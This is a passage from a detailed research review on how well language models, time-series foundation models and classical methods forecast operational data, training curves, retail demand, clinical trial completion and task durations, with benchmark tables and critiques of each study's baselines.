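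The list of local changes helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more on windows with a lasting jump than on windows where the cycle itself changed. With only that list, its score fell from 0.890 to 0.294 on the first kind and from 0.975 to 0.914 on the second. Changing the daily pattern means altering many values consistently, which is harder than moving part of a forecast up or down. Written notes of the kind organizations keep are a separate and harder test. At least one result on planned changes is encouraging. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) found that frontier language models did better than the foundation models that can take such changes as input.

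### Why do long forecasts go wrong?

The models' clearest measured fault is writing the wrong number of values on long forecasts. They almost always produced the number requested on short forecasts. On forecasts of 480–600 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 38.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2.3%, although the prompt told them to count the values before finishing. Liu and colleagues cut off surplus values and padded forecasts that were too short. Skipping a value could make a forecast much less accurate for a series with a daily cycle, because one skipped hour on the third day would put every later value an hour out of place.

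They didn't measure how much of the error this causes, but two other results fit the explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 1.077 and 1.147 on the longer forecasts with the description of the future in its prompt, so a lack of information can't be its only problem there. MoiraiAgent avoids the fault by starting with a forecast of the right length from Moirai-2, which GPT-5.6 Sol then edits by running code. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol alone, given the same description, grew from 4.6% on the short forecasts to 22.9% on the longest. But the agent also starts from a better forecast, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of length.

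Other explanations come from different tasks, and none of these sources tests them on forecasts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models' accuracy per step falls as a task gets longer, and that mistakes already in the context make further mistakes more likely. A long forecast is a similar task, since the model reads its own earlier values before writing each new one. *SepSeq* (2026) cites evidence that language models corrupt long sequences when they copy them, which would hurt a forecast that mostly repeats a past cycle.

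Alexander Denev, co-founder of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics, says in the Risk.net article *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* that large models forecast poorly because they learned from data that may no longer be relevant and can't adapt when conditions change. The article offers no test of this, and Denev's firm sells inflation forecasts made with simpler models. Old training data also wouldn't explain why pretrained foundation models did so much better than language models on the same windows.

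Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found in *TFRBench* that having Gemini 3 Pro reason in writing before giving its numbers cut its MASE from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power and from 0.821 to 0.672 on sales of car parts. On Amazon's share price, written reasoning raised MASE from 0.715 to 1.114. They call the problem "narrative bias", meaning the model invents causes for movements that are mostly noise.

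Asking models to predict future events as well could make their forecasts even worse. On cloud server workloads, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rose from 1.123 to 5.460. Server load depends mainly on internal processes, so outside news was a distraction, and the same may be true of many internal queues. On solar power, the foundation model TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.732, still better than Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning. The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because Ahamed and colleagues kept only windows where their own reasoning system, given real future events, beat the seasonal naive forecast.

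### Short forecasts with a description attached

Training a language model produces a log that resembles status data, with a measured value over time, a list of settings and often a written description. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 682 training runs. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and predicted the measured value at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the run's planned length. The language-model forecasters also saw the settings, the description and excerpts of the code. The skill scores below use the last observed value as the baseline.

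The study compared five families of forecaster:

- curve fitters, which extend the observed part of the curve (the best, LC-PFN, is a neural network pretrained on artificial learning curves)
- the general foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5
- predictors trained on past runs
- language models available only through their makers, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5
- language models that anyone can download

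| Type of run | Best curve fitter | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (first training on text) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning (training on rewards) | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Runs shared by the public, mixed types | 0.07 | 0.30 |

On the smooth curves of the first two types, the best language models matched or somewhat outperformed the best curve fitter. On pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, and no general foundation model scored above 0.46. The best language models led by more on the noisy reward curves, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, but results varied greatly between language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on rewards, worse than repeating the last value. Every method lost most of its skill on the publicly shared runs, largely because their logs had few measurements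 and were noisy.

The language models beat the foundation models here, the opposite of the result in GIFT-Eval-CTX. One likely reason is that the language models had to write only eight values instead of hundreds, with no daily cycle to follow. Another is that learning curves have a typical shape, which language models may have learned from published logs and papers.

Adding the written description and code had mixed effects. They raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43 on rewards but lowered it by 0.19 on fine-tuning. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 0.11 on pretraining. In a separate check on 200 runs, with the curve and settings held fixed, neither the description nor the code gave a consistent gain. Zhao and colleagues note that the text was rarely specific to the run.

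Text that described a specific change was much more useful. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the observed 20%. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run that would end with the lower error in all 36 pairs. Picking the current leader was right 46% of the time. This suggests that a note about something that hasn't yet affected the numbers can improve a forecast a lot, while a generic project summary adds little.

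Records of similar past cases helped even more. When the prompt included the full curves of the three most similar past runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 39%. But a numerical method, FT-PFN, did just as well with the same three curves (0.82 against 0.80). On 129 later runs, a set of decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76, against 0.74 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An organization with a good archive of comparable cases may therefore not need a language model to use it. Running the language models as agents with files, code and a search tool cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single call and changed skill by at most 0.11.

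A side experiment tested forecasts of the best score an AI research agent had reached so far. That score stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, much like a project's count of completed milestones. On single runs, no forecaster beat repeating the last value. The language models predicted gains that didn't happen, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings raised its error by 27%. Forecasts for a whole group of runs were better. Given the first 20% of every run on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tasks by how much improvement was still to come with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.54 for the best baseline.

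### When is a fitted method enough?

Jerome and Simon's comparison of foundation models with older methods includes no language models, but it helps show when an organization can do without any pretrained model. On the six datasets where an older method was ahead almost from the start, nearly all the series were smooth, meaning each value was close to the one before. In five of the six, the typical change from one point to the next was at most 11% of the overall spread. The best method on each was the naive forecast, exponential smoothing or ARIMA, and its error on the full history was 1% to 15% lower than the best foundation model's.

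Results are similar at short range for a fund that tracks the American stock market. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a random walk with a constant drift had an error of 0.79% one day ahead, while two foundation models had errors of 0.80% and 0.82%. Foundation models did better at 252 days, where the best had an error of 8.34%, against 9.74% for the random walk. An organization's backlog probably behaves like these series if it is large and changes little from day to day. New arrivals per hour have strong cycles and are more like the pedestrian counts in Jerome and Simon's data, where the best foundation model's MASE was 0.381 and the best older method's was 1.291.

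Older methods can also beat foundation models on short seasonal series once they have the whole history. Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a foundation model for such series, but an older method eventually overtook it on five of the ten they studied. On monthly hospital data with only 50 training points, exponential smoothing had an error of 0.831, compared with 1.218 for the best foundation model. On another monthly series, ARIMA had an error of 0.602 and the foundation model 2.061. Training the foundation models further on the series rarely helped. The usual method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, reduced the error by a median of 0.6%, but increased it by up to 52% on short series.

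Jerome and Simon could not predict from a dataset's features which kind of method would win. A classifier that used the length, seasonality, noise and memory of each series was right 40% of the time, while always answering "foundation model" was right 53% of the time. For series their rule doesn't cover, they suggest a pilot that fits the older methods on 5% to 10% of the data. This makes sense for an organization that will only ever have a little history. An organization that already has several years of records should fit the older methods on all of them, because those methods sometimes needed much more data than the pilot uses to get ahead.

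An organization should also run the pilot on the individual series it needs to forecast. When a collection had many series, Jerome and Simon averaged dozens of them into one, which smooths out much of the noise in a single team's queue. Computing time is not an obstacle, since they fitted all the older methods on all 30 datasets in about an hour without a graphics processor.

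## Do written notes and planned events improve a numerical forecast?

Past counts don't reflect next Tuesday's planned outage, a campaign that starts in two weeks, or a large customer who gave notice yesterday, but someone has usually written these down in a change calendar, an email or a status update. A language model can read that text directly, whereas a numerical method can use the information only after a person turns it into numbers. In the training runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, a note about one specific upcoming change helped the forecast a lot, and a general description did not.

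### What can text add?

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand, each pairing a series with a text that a good forecast depends on. In one task, customers will be unable to reach a cash machine for a stated period, so withdrawals will drop to zero. The texts carry five kinds of information, and most organizations' records hold examples of each:

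- fixed facts about the series, such as that it measures solar power and must be zero at night
- facts about the past that the numbers don't show, such as that maintenance on a sensor caused the regular dips
- known future events, such as a stock shortage that will cap sales
- the values of related quantities
- causes, meaning which of those quantities actually drive the series

Prompting language models with both the past numbers and the text beat every other method tested, including statistical methods and foundation models given only the numbers. But the language models sometimes made large errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B ranked about equally on a typical task, yet GPT-4o's average error was 0.274 against Llama's 0.159, probably because of a few very large errors. The gap was widest on tasks with causal information, where GPT-4o's average error was 0.858 and Llama's was 0.398.

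For some tasks, Williams and colleagues changed the series to fit the text, for example by setting the cash machine's withdrawals to zero. The notes and their dates are therefore always correct in these tasks, whereas real maintenance windows can move and campaigns can start late.

### Does the gain come from the text?

To test whether the text helps, a tester can have the same model forecast the same series with the series' own text, with no text, and with text from another series. If the forecast made with the other series' text is as good as the one made with the series' own text, the content of the text did not improve the forecast.

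Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, ran this test on 904 stretches of data from 25 public datasets. A language model wrote a text for each stretch after seeing both its past and future values. It was told to describe a scenario that would help to predict the future. GPT-5.2 then forecast each stretch with and without the text, and the researchers kept a text only if it improved the forecast. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole range of possible values with the value that occurred, and for which lower is better.

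Every language model tested made better forecasts with the kept text for a series than with no text, while text from another series gave no gain. The rejected texts made forecasts worse, even though they were also written by a model that had seen the outcome, so a plausible note can make a forecast worse.

GPT-5.2's own gain on the kept texts is nearly guaranteed, because GPT-5.2 chose them. DoubleCast, which adds layers that read text to the foundation model Chronos, gives more convincing evidence that text helps. Its error was 0.231, against 0.278 for plain Chronos. The whole advantage came from having the right text, since DoubleCast's error rose by 18% without the text, to about Chronos's level, and by 27% with another series' text, to slightly worse than Chronos.

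Like the descriptions of the future that Liu and colleagues supplied, these texts were based on the actual outcomes, so the gains are larger than an organization should expect. Zheng and colleagues then tested DoubleCast, without further training, on three real-world collections with texts written from templates. Its error was 1% to 5% lower than Chronos's on two of them and 23% to 38% higher on the third, partly because the forecasts there were longer than any in its training. They also found that DoubleCast could spread an event over too many days when the text placed it in a specific part of the period, such as the first two days.

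In *Fidel-TS* (2025), a forecaster that used text about the forecast period, such as scheduled weather descriptions, beat the best numbers-only method, but one that used text only about the past did not. Replacing the correct text with random or empty strings made forecasts much worse. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared methods with and without text on 14 tasks and found no general gain. Text helped most when the numerical model was fairly weak and the text contained information missing from the series. A large gain over a weak baseline may therefore shrink once the organization uses a better numerical model.

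### What happens with real news?

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) replaced written scenarios with real events. Search agents collected web reports published by the forecast date about electricity demand and the weather in large cities. The system kept an event only if two checking agents both confirmed that it was real and agreed on its date. The table gives average errors for forecasts three days ahead, in standard deviations of the series.

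| Forecast | Chronos-2, history only | Claude Opus 5, history only | Claude Opus 5, history and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, hourly | 0.693 | 0.808 | 0.639 |
| Weather, daily high and low | 1.032 | 1.016 | 0.707 |
| Electricity, hourly | 0.474 | 0.484 | 0.423 |
| Electricity, daily high and low | 1.014 | 0.926 | 0.753 |

When given the events, Claude Opus 5 had 8% to 11% less error than Chronos-2 on hourly values and 26% to 31% less on daily highs and lows. The four other language models also improved with events, but none of them consistently beat the foundation models on hourly values. On share prices, repeating the last value beat every other method.

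These are probably the best results so far for real text, but the foundation models received no information about events. News from before the forecast date very likely includes weather forecasts, and a planner could give those to a numerical model as a column of expected temperatures. The study has no such baseline, so it can't show that a language model uses a weather forecast better than an ordinary regression does. Experts who audited 500 cases also found eight with information from after the forecast date, mostly in the electricity data.

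### Can an agent find the right note?

In all of these tests, the model receives the useful text along with the series, but in an organization that text may be in one document among thousands. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) turns 279 forecasting tasks into search problems with 10,342 documents. For each task, it splits the correct text across several documents and adds others designed to mislead. Some of these describe a similar event at another site or in another period, and some describe a past pattern that the series never had. A careful reader could rule out every one of them by checking the site, the dates or the numbers.

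Research agents searched the documents and wrote a summary, which a forecaster used. The table gives the error (scaled CRPS) over all 279 tasks for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompted directly, and for MoiraiAgent, which here ran on the same model with forecasting tools.

| Text given to the forecaster | Gemini, direct prompt | MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Correct text | 0.253 | 0.228 |
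| Summary by Codex (OpenAI's agent) | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Summary by OpenDR | 0.566 | 0.421 |
| Summary by Bench2Future | 0.649 | 0.539 |

The correct text reduced the error by 26% for Gemini and 36% for MoiraiAgent. Codex's summary reduced it by about 10% for MoiraiAgent and hardly at all for Gemini, and the weaker agents' summaries made both forecasters much less accurate than they were with no text. In Tang and colleagues' closer comparison on a subset of tasks, using Gemini alone, the correct text cut the error roughly in half, while Codex's summary gave no measurable gain. Removing the misleading material from the summary recovered about half of the possible improvement. Giving Gemini the full documents that held the evidence led to larger errors than giving it no text.

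Codex recovered only 28% of the relevant evidence, and the other agents recovered 3% to 4%. Documents that contradicted the past values in the series misled the agents most often, though the agents could have caught this error by checking the documents against the numbers. On the 80 tasks that experts wrote, Codex found 26% of the evidence that explained the past but only 16% of the evidence about the forecast period, which includes planned maintenance and announced policy changes.

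An ordinary company folder probably holds fewer documents that closely resemble the right one but, unlike this collection, it also has contradictory and outdated versions. Avoiding the open search is safer. If a change calendar already lists events by service and date, a simple query can put the relevant entries into the prompt.

### How does Trip.com's agent revise a forecast?

The revision agent that Liao and colleagues built at Trip.com makes a few permitted kinds of edit to a copy of the baseline, TimesFM's forecast, and the system logs each one. A revision runs as follows:

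1. For each event in the period, the agent looks up the dates, the sales on the matching days of earlier years, and any lessons from previous forecasts. Its instructions are to make no edit if the baseline already allows for the event.
2. The agent proposes an edit, with the dates, the size, the evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. For a long forecast, it may propose a list of edits, one set per event.
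3. A program checks the edit. It refuses edits outside the forecast period and can refuse duplicates.
4. When the actual sales arrive, the system compares them with both the baseline and the edited forecast and stores a lesson for next time.

On 1 February 2026 the system forecast sales for the next 23 days, which included the Spring Festival. TimesFM predicted between 842 and 1,449 sales a day for the holiday, in units the company had rescaled for privacy. The agent replaced these predictions with the sales from the matching days in 2025, the first three of which were 347, 438 and 465. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales. Its lower rows come from a second forecast, which the system made on 31 December 2025 for the following 126 days. Prophet is a widely used program that fits a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects.

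| Period | Prophet | TimesFM | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival, forecast on 1 February | 156% | 263% | 33% |
| New Year, forecast on 31 December | 39% | 52% | 5% |
| Spring Festival, forecast on 31 December | 168% | 242% | 30% |
| Qingming Festival, forecast on 31 December | 31% | 53% | 29% |
| Labor Day, forecast on 31 December | 38% | 103% | 12% |
| All 126 days | 27% | 38% | 19% |

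The Spring Festival figures cover only one route and one holiday. TimesFM had no calendar, and Prophet had only two earlier Spring Festivals to learn from. Liao and colleagues didn't include the obvious simple baseline, which is to copy last year's festival days. The agent's logged edit was that same copy, so the baseline would have scored about the same 33%. (The 2025 reference period had eight days and the 2026 holiday nine, so a planner would have had to choose one more value.) The experiment shows that an agent can find and apply a sensible rule without help, which could save a lot of work across thousands of routes, but it doesn't show that the agent forecasts better than the rule.

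In the longer forecast, the agent also scaled last year's festival sales for the change in normal demand, and its holiday error was 30%. Its advantage came from about 20 holiday days, and over the full 126 days its average miss in sales was slightly larger than Prophet's (186 against 183).

Liao and colleagues tested the stored lessons on three ordinary weeks. In the second week, the agent did slightly worse with its lessons than without them. In the third, its average miss was 60 with them and 93 without. By then the main lesson was that sales had been running 18% above the baseline. A planner could apply that lesson without a language model by multiplying the next baseline forecast by last week's ratio of sales to baseline.

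### When do people's own adjustments help?

Planners have adjusted computer forecasts by hand for decades. In the best-known study of the practice, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

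A likely reason is that planners make a big change when they have specific information, such as a lost contract, and a small one when a recent number looks odd. Trip.com's Spring Festival edits were large cuts (52% and 63% below the baseline) based on an event with a known date, the kind of edit that already works when people make it. Predicting how much a new campaign will raise sales would be a harder test.

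Language models may also overreact to recent numbers. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) had models choose how much stock to order in each round before demand was known. In one version, GPT-4o moved its next order toward the latest demand 82.5% of the time after small errors and 100% of the time after large ones. Human participants left the order unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. If each round's demand is independent of the last, adjusting toward the latest demand only adds noise. However, the study measured orders rather than forecasts, and GPT-4o is an old model.

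In *JudgeCast* (2026), a language model considers each outside factor that affects electricity prices and marks the hours when the price should be above or below a fixed base forecast, and by how much. Examples of failure include an edit in the wrong direction, an edit to a forecast that was already accurate, and an edit that kept pushing one way after the error had reversed. Editing an already accurate forecast resembles the small adjustments that hurt accuracy at the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied. An organization can check for this problem by grouping its logged edits by size and direction and comparing the accuracy of each group with that of the unedited forecasts.

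### Should the language model write the numbers at all?

If a language model edits a forecast directly, a bad edit can spoil a daily pattern that the numerical model had right. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the language model to choosing among several continuations that a numerical foundation model produces for the next stretch of time. The language model ranks them against the text, or abstains if the text isn't relevant to that stretch, and later scores the completed forecasts. This improved on the foundation model alone across two foundation models and four language models. But the language model can't choose a future that the foundation model never produces, so a note about a closed cash machine can't lead to the right forecast if none of the continuations falls to zero.

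Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, give the language model's forecast to the foundation model as an extra input series. The language model forecasts several times, and the foundation model uses the spread of those forecasts as a second input to adjust how much it relies on the language model at each step. After training both models, they report up to 12% less error than leading foundation models and language models such as GPT-4o. Training needs many series with matching text, and they generated most of that text with a language model.

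### What have tests in retail found?

Amazon's existing forecasts anticipated the Christmas rush but missed smaller surges, such as demand for Easter products. In *LLMForecaster*, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2024) at Amazon trained a small language model to make adjustments that planners otherwise make by hand. The model used product titles, descriptions, prices and past forecasts to predict how far each forecast should be scaled up or down, 12 weeks ahead. The researchers tested it on 48 later weeks and five holidays. All four trained versions reduced the error for every holiday, by 0.1 to 1.05 percentage points, with error measured as half the total absolute miss divided by total demand. Most of these gains were statistically significant. A version without the extra training of the language model did no better than the existing forecasts.

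The model missed the Easter surge unless the prompt also contained the number of weeks between the forecast date and the nearest holidays. The study counted a product as a holiday product if its title or description contained the holiday's name. A planner could use the same word search to find the Easter products and raise their forecasts by last year's average increase. That baseline might capture much of the gain, but the study doesn't include it.

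A more modest use is to have a language model check forecasts and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed language models charts of a series and its forecast and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. In artificial examples, they had spoiled half of the forecasts by shifting them, changing the trend, stretching the cycle or adding spikes. On these examples, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.88, and a human expert had 0.97. F1 combines the share of bad forecasts that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, up to a maximum of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the newer Claude 4 models.

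All the models that checked the forecasts were worst at noticing a missing sales spike for an upcoming promotion, the error a planner would most want help catching. The charts showed that past promotions had raised sales, and the prompt gave the date of the next one.

Bhan and colleagues also ran the check on 1,000 real retail forecasts from Chronos. At first the models rejected the vast majority, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. Even then, the share flagged ranged from 2% to nearly 40%, depending on the model. The flagged forecasts had a median error 17% to 74% higher than the rest. But the models may simply have flagged products with erratic sales, which are hard for any method to forecast. The study doesn't compare the models with a simple rule that flags the most erratic series.

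## Can a model tell from its records whether a project or case will finish, and when?

Fezzi audited language models' forecasts of which cancer trials would finish, using the past versions of each trial's entry that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps. These versions show what the entry held before anyone knew the outcome. The audit comes closer than the other tests below to forecasting projects from a status register, because a trial register works much like a project register. Each trial has a sponsor, a plan, a target number of patients and a status that the sponsor updates until the trial completes or stops early.

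### Forecasts for 675 cancer trials

The main test covered 675 trials that started after 2015, of which 166 stopped early. In October 2026, four language models estimated each trial's probability of completion from its entry. The baselines were the completion rate of earlier trials (84.2%) and a boosted tree trained on those trials. The last column of the table covers 136 other trials, which ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of 1 December 2025.

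| Forecaster | AUC, full record | Brier score, full record | AUC, no enrollment field | Brier score, no enrollment field | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Boosted tree | 0.716 | 0.159 | 0.556 | 0.197 | 0.566 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.899 | 0.113 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.129 | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.150 | 0.590 |
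| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.223 | 0.716 | 0.258 | 0.574 |

On the full record, Claude Opus 5.5 had a skill score of 48% against the base rate, and the tree had 18%. A sponsor couldn't expect forecasts this good for trials still running, because the entries contained a clue to the outcome and the models' training data covered many of the trials.

The number of patients was the clue. While a trial runs, the register shows how many patients the sponsor plans to enroll. When the trial ends, the actual number replaces the plan, and it is usually low if the trial stopped early. The median was 96 patients for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones. Ranking trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrollment gave an AUC of 0.755, better than the tree with all its fields. Ranking them by planned enrollment, the only enrollment figure available at the start, gave 0.455, no better than guessing.

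Without the enrollment field, the tree's AUC fell to 0.556 and its Brier score became slightly worse than the base rate's. Giving it planned enrollment instead hardly helped. The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051 in AUC, so the leak had inflated the tree's AUC more than theirs. Claude's lead over the tree grew from 0.21 to 0.34.

Recruitment so far would be a fair input for a trial that is still running, because a sponsor that stored its patient count every month could compare that count with the plan on any forecast date.

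### Did the models recognize the trials?

To test whether the models remembered the trials, Fezzi removed the title, registration number and enrollment from each entry and asked for the registration number, which can't be worked out from a trial's design. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognized a trial was useless, because each said yes for at least 89% of the trials.

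The models often recalled the outcome too. When they gave a definite one, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. Another version of the prompt gave only the registration number and title and invited the model to use anything it remembered. All four models then ranked the trials about as well as they had from the full design without enrollment, with AUCs within 0.016, so the design details added nothing measurable once a model could identify the trial.

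Testing on the newest cases is a common way to guard against a model answering from memory, but it would have failed here. Sponsors typically post results about a year after a trial completes, and every trial in the test had finished collecting its main data before Claude's cutoff of June 2026. Claude also gave the exact registration number for 66% of the trials that posted results from 2025 on. Its AUC without enrollment was 0.886 for that group and 0.915 for trials that posted by 2022, but such a small drop does little to rule out memory.

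### Trials that ended after the training cutoff

For the 136 later trials, 35 of which were terminated, Fezzi used the last version of each entry before its status changed to completed or terminated, again leaving out enrollment. Claude's AUC of 0.722 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.804) is clearly better than guessing, and so is GPT-5.5's 0.647. The intervals for Gemini, DeepSeek and the tree all include 0.5. Claude led the tree, which was itself hardly better than guessing, by 0.156, but that lead is not quite established because its interval (−0.007 to 0.305) includes zero.

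Claude's score may still partly reflect memory, because 93 of the 136 trials ended before its own cutoff. The other 43 ended in July 2026 or later, after every published cutoff. Claude scored 0.824 on them, but only nine had stopped, so one or two different outcomes would change that figure a lot.

However, memory probably doesn't explain why Claude did better than GPT-5.5. If it did, the gap should be widest on the 93 trials that only Claude could have seen. But the gap was 0.010 on those trials, compared with 0.237 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. Comparisons with Gemini also suggested this, though less clearly.

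The later trials may also have been harder to predict. An interim analysis was the stated reason for only one of the nine that stopped in or after July 2026. The stated reasons for the others were the sponsor's decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply, and a trial's design reveals little about these. Company projects often stop for similar reasons.

None of the prompts contained progress information, such as time elapsed, missed dates or written updates, so the audit measures how well a model can judge a plan. A model given real status data might do better, but the baseline would improve too, because a simple rule can flag trials that are past their planned end date.

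### Were the probabilities any good?

DeepSeek was the only language model with a worse Brier score than the base rate on the 675 trials, with or without enrollment, mainly because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. When Fezzi ran the same prompts six times on 150 trials, DeepSeek's answer switched between 0 and 100 on 21% of them, while the other models' answers typically varied by about two percentage points.

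All four models were too pessimistic on average, with mean forecasts of 66% to 71% when 75% of the trials completed. Recalibration, using a correction rule fitted to one half of the trials and applied to the other, helped every model. DeepSeek's Brier score on the full record improved from 0.223 to 0.148 and Claude's from 0.101 to 0.091.

These Brier scores all come from trials that the models could have seen in training. For the 136 later trials, the audit reports only AUC, even in its appendix, so we can't tell whether the models' probabilities would have beaten the base rate. The constant forecast of 84.2% would have scored 0.201 on those trials. The models' Brier scores on them are the most important missing numbers for an organization that needs probabilities to set a budget reserve.

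Under the narrower definition of failure, which counts only trials that stopped for lack of effect, 94% of the test trials succeed and a constant forecast scores 0.057 (lower is better). None of the four language models beat that with its raw probabilities, and the best, Claude, scored 0.089. After recalibration, all four beat it, with scores of 0.041 to 0.055.

### How long will a ticket take?

Software teams record bugs and tasks as issues in trackers such as Jira, which resemble ordinary office records more than a trial register does. *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues* (Nastos, Diamantopoulos and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether developers will actively work on an issue for under half a day, up to two days, up to five days, or longer, using issues from six Apache projects. The method combines small classifiers trained on each issue's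 text, priority, component and assignee, and doesn't prompt a language model for a forecast.

The method chose the right category for between 50% of issues (Hive) and 67% (Mesos). Nastos and colleagues report no simple baseline, so these figures don't show how much the fields helped. If half of Hive's issues took more than five days, always answering "more than five days" would be right just as often. The researchers also split the issues at random instead of by date, which let the classifiers learn from issues that developers resolved after the ones in the test.

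The obvious baseline is the median time past issues took to close. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) reports a median of 18.09 days for 21,166 GitHub issues in scientific workflow software, although the longest took more than four years. Only 69% of the issues had closed, so the true median is probably higher. A constant forecast of 18 days will be badly wrong for the slowest issues, but a language model must beat it to be useful for planning.

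### Estimates of effort

Many software teams estimate the effort each task will take before starting it, using a relative scale called story points. In *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict the points for tasks in four open-source projects, before and after fine-tuning it on each project's earlier tasks. The table shows how many points the predictions were off by, on average.

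| Project | Tasks | Llama, untuned | Llama, fine-tuned | Best earlier trained model | Most a constant forecast could miss by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 4,320 | 17.05 | 4.25 | 4.30 | 16 |
| Mesos | 414 | 7.40 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| Talend Data Quality | 73 | 7.13 | 5.13 | 4.22 | 7.4 |
| Usergrid | 100 | 11.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The study didn't test a constant baseline, but always forecasting a project's median would give an average error no larger than the project's standard deviation (last column). If the test tasks resemble the rest of each project, the untuned model did worse than the median on three of the four projects, and much worse on two. Fine-tuning made it the best model on three projects, although its tiny lead on Data Management could be chance. We can't tell from the standard deviations whether the fine-tuned model beat the median, because the median's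 actual error may be well below them.

A more basic problem with using story points to forecast delivery is that they are the team's own estimates. A model that predicts them perfectly has learned to reproduce those estimates, including the mistakes, rather than to predict how long the work took.

A team with little history can put a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that comparisons between pairs of tasks, which are easier for people to provide than scores, also made the models' estimates more accurate when used as examples.

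### How much longer will a case take?

Loan applications, hospital visits and expense claims go through a series of steps, and the software that handles them usually records each step and when it happened. A forecaster can use this event log to predict how much longer a case will take.

*Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn, 2026) compares two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on five public logs, with neural networks trained from scratch on each log and with foundation models for tables. It also includes a trivial baseline called "Majority", which presumably predicts a constant for times. The table gives a rescaled mean squared error for remaining time, which is comparable only within a row.

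| Event log | Trivial baseline | Best other model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPI20PTC | 1.59 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| BPI20RfP | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| BPI20TPD | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| BPI12 | 1.39 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| BPI17 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On BPI12, a log of loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, the trivial baseline beat every model. On the other four logs the best models clearly beat the baseline, though on one of them, BPI17, three of the five models tested lost to it. On BPI12, 23% and 25% of the language models' errors in predicting the next step came from predicting that a case was over when it wasn't, a mistake the two networks trained from scratch never made.

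Llama's lead on BPI17 is within the variation between runs, and its run took 113 minutes, compared with 2.5 for the nearest rival. Fertig and colleagues gave the language models arbitrary symbols in place of step names, so the models couldn't use the names' meanings.

Meaning mattered a great deal in a test of a larger model. *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs* (Padella, de Leoni and Dumas, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 finished cases in a prompt and asked it to predict the total time of cases still running. The paper compared its predictions with those of CatBoost, a boosted tree method, and PGTNet, a neural network designed for event logs. The table gives the average error in minutes.

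| Process | CatBoost, 100 cases | PGTNet, 100 cases | Gemini, 100 cases | Gemini, names replaced by codes | PGTNet, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 9,394 | 8,856 | 6,508 | 9,246 | 3,888 |
| Bank account closures | 6,393 | 4,753 | 2,265 | 3,880 | 1,245 |
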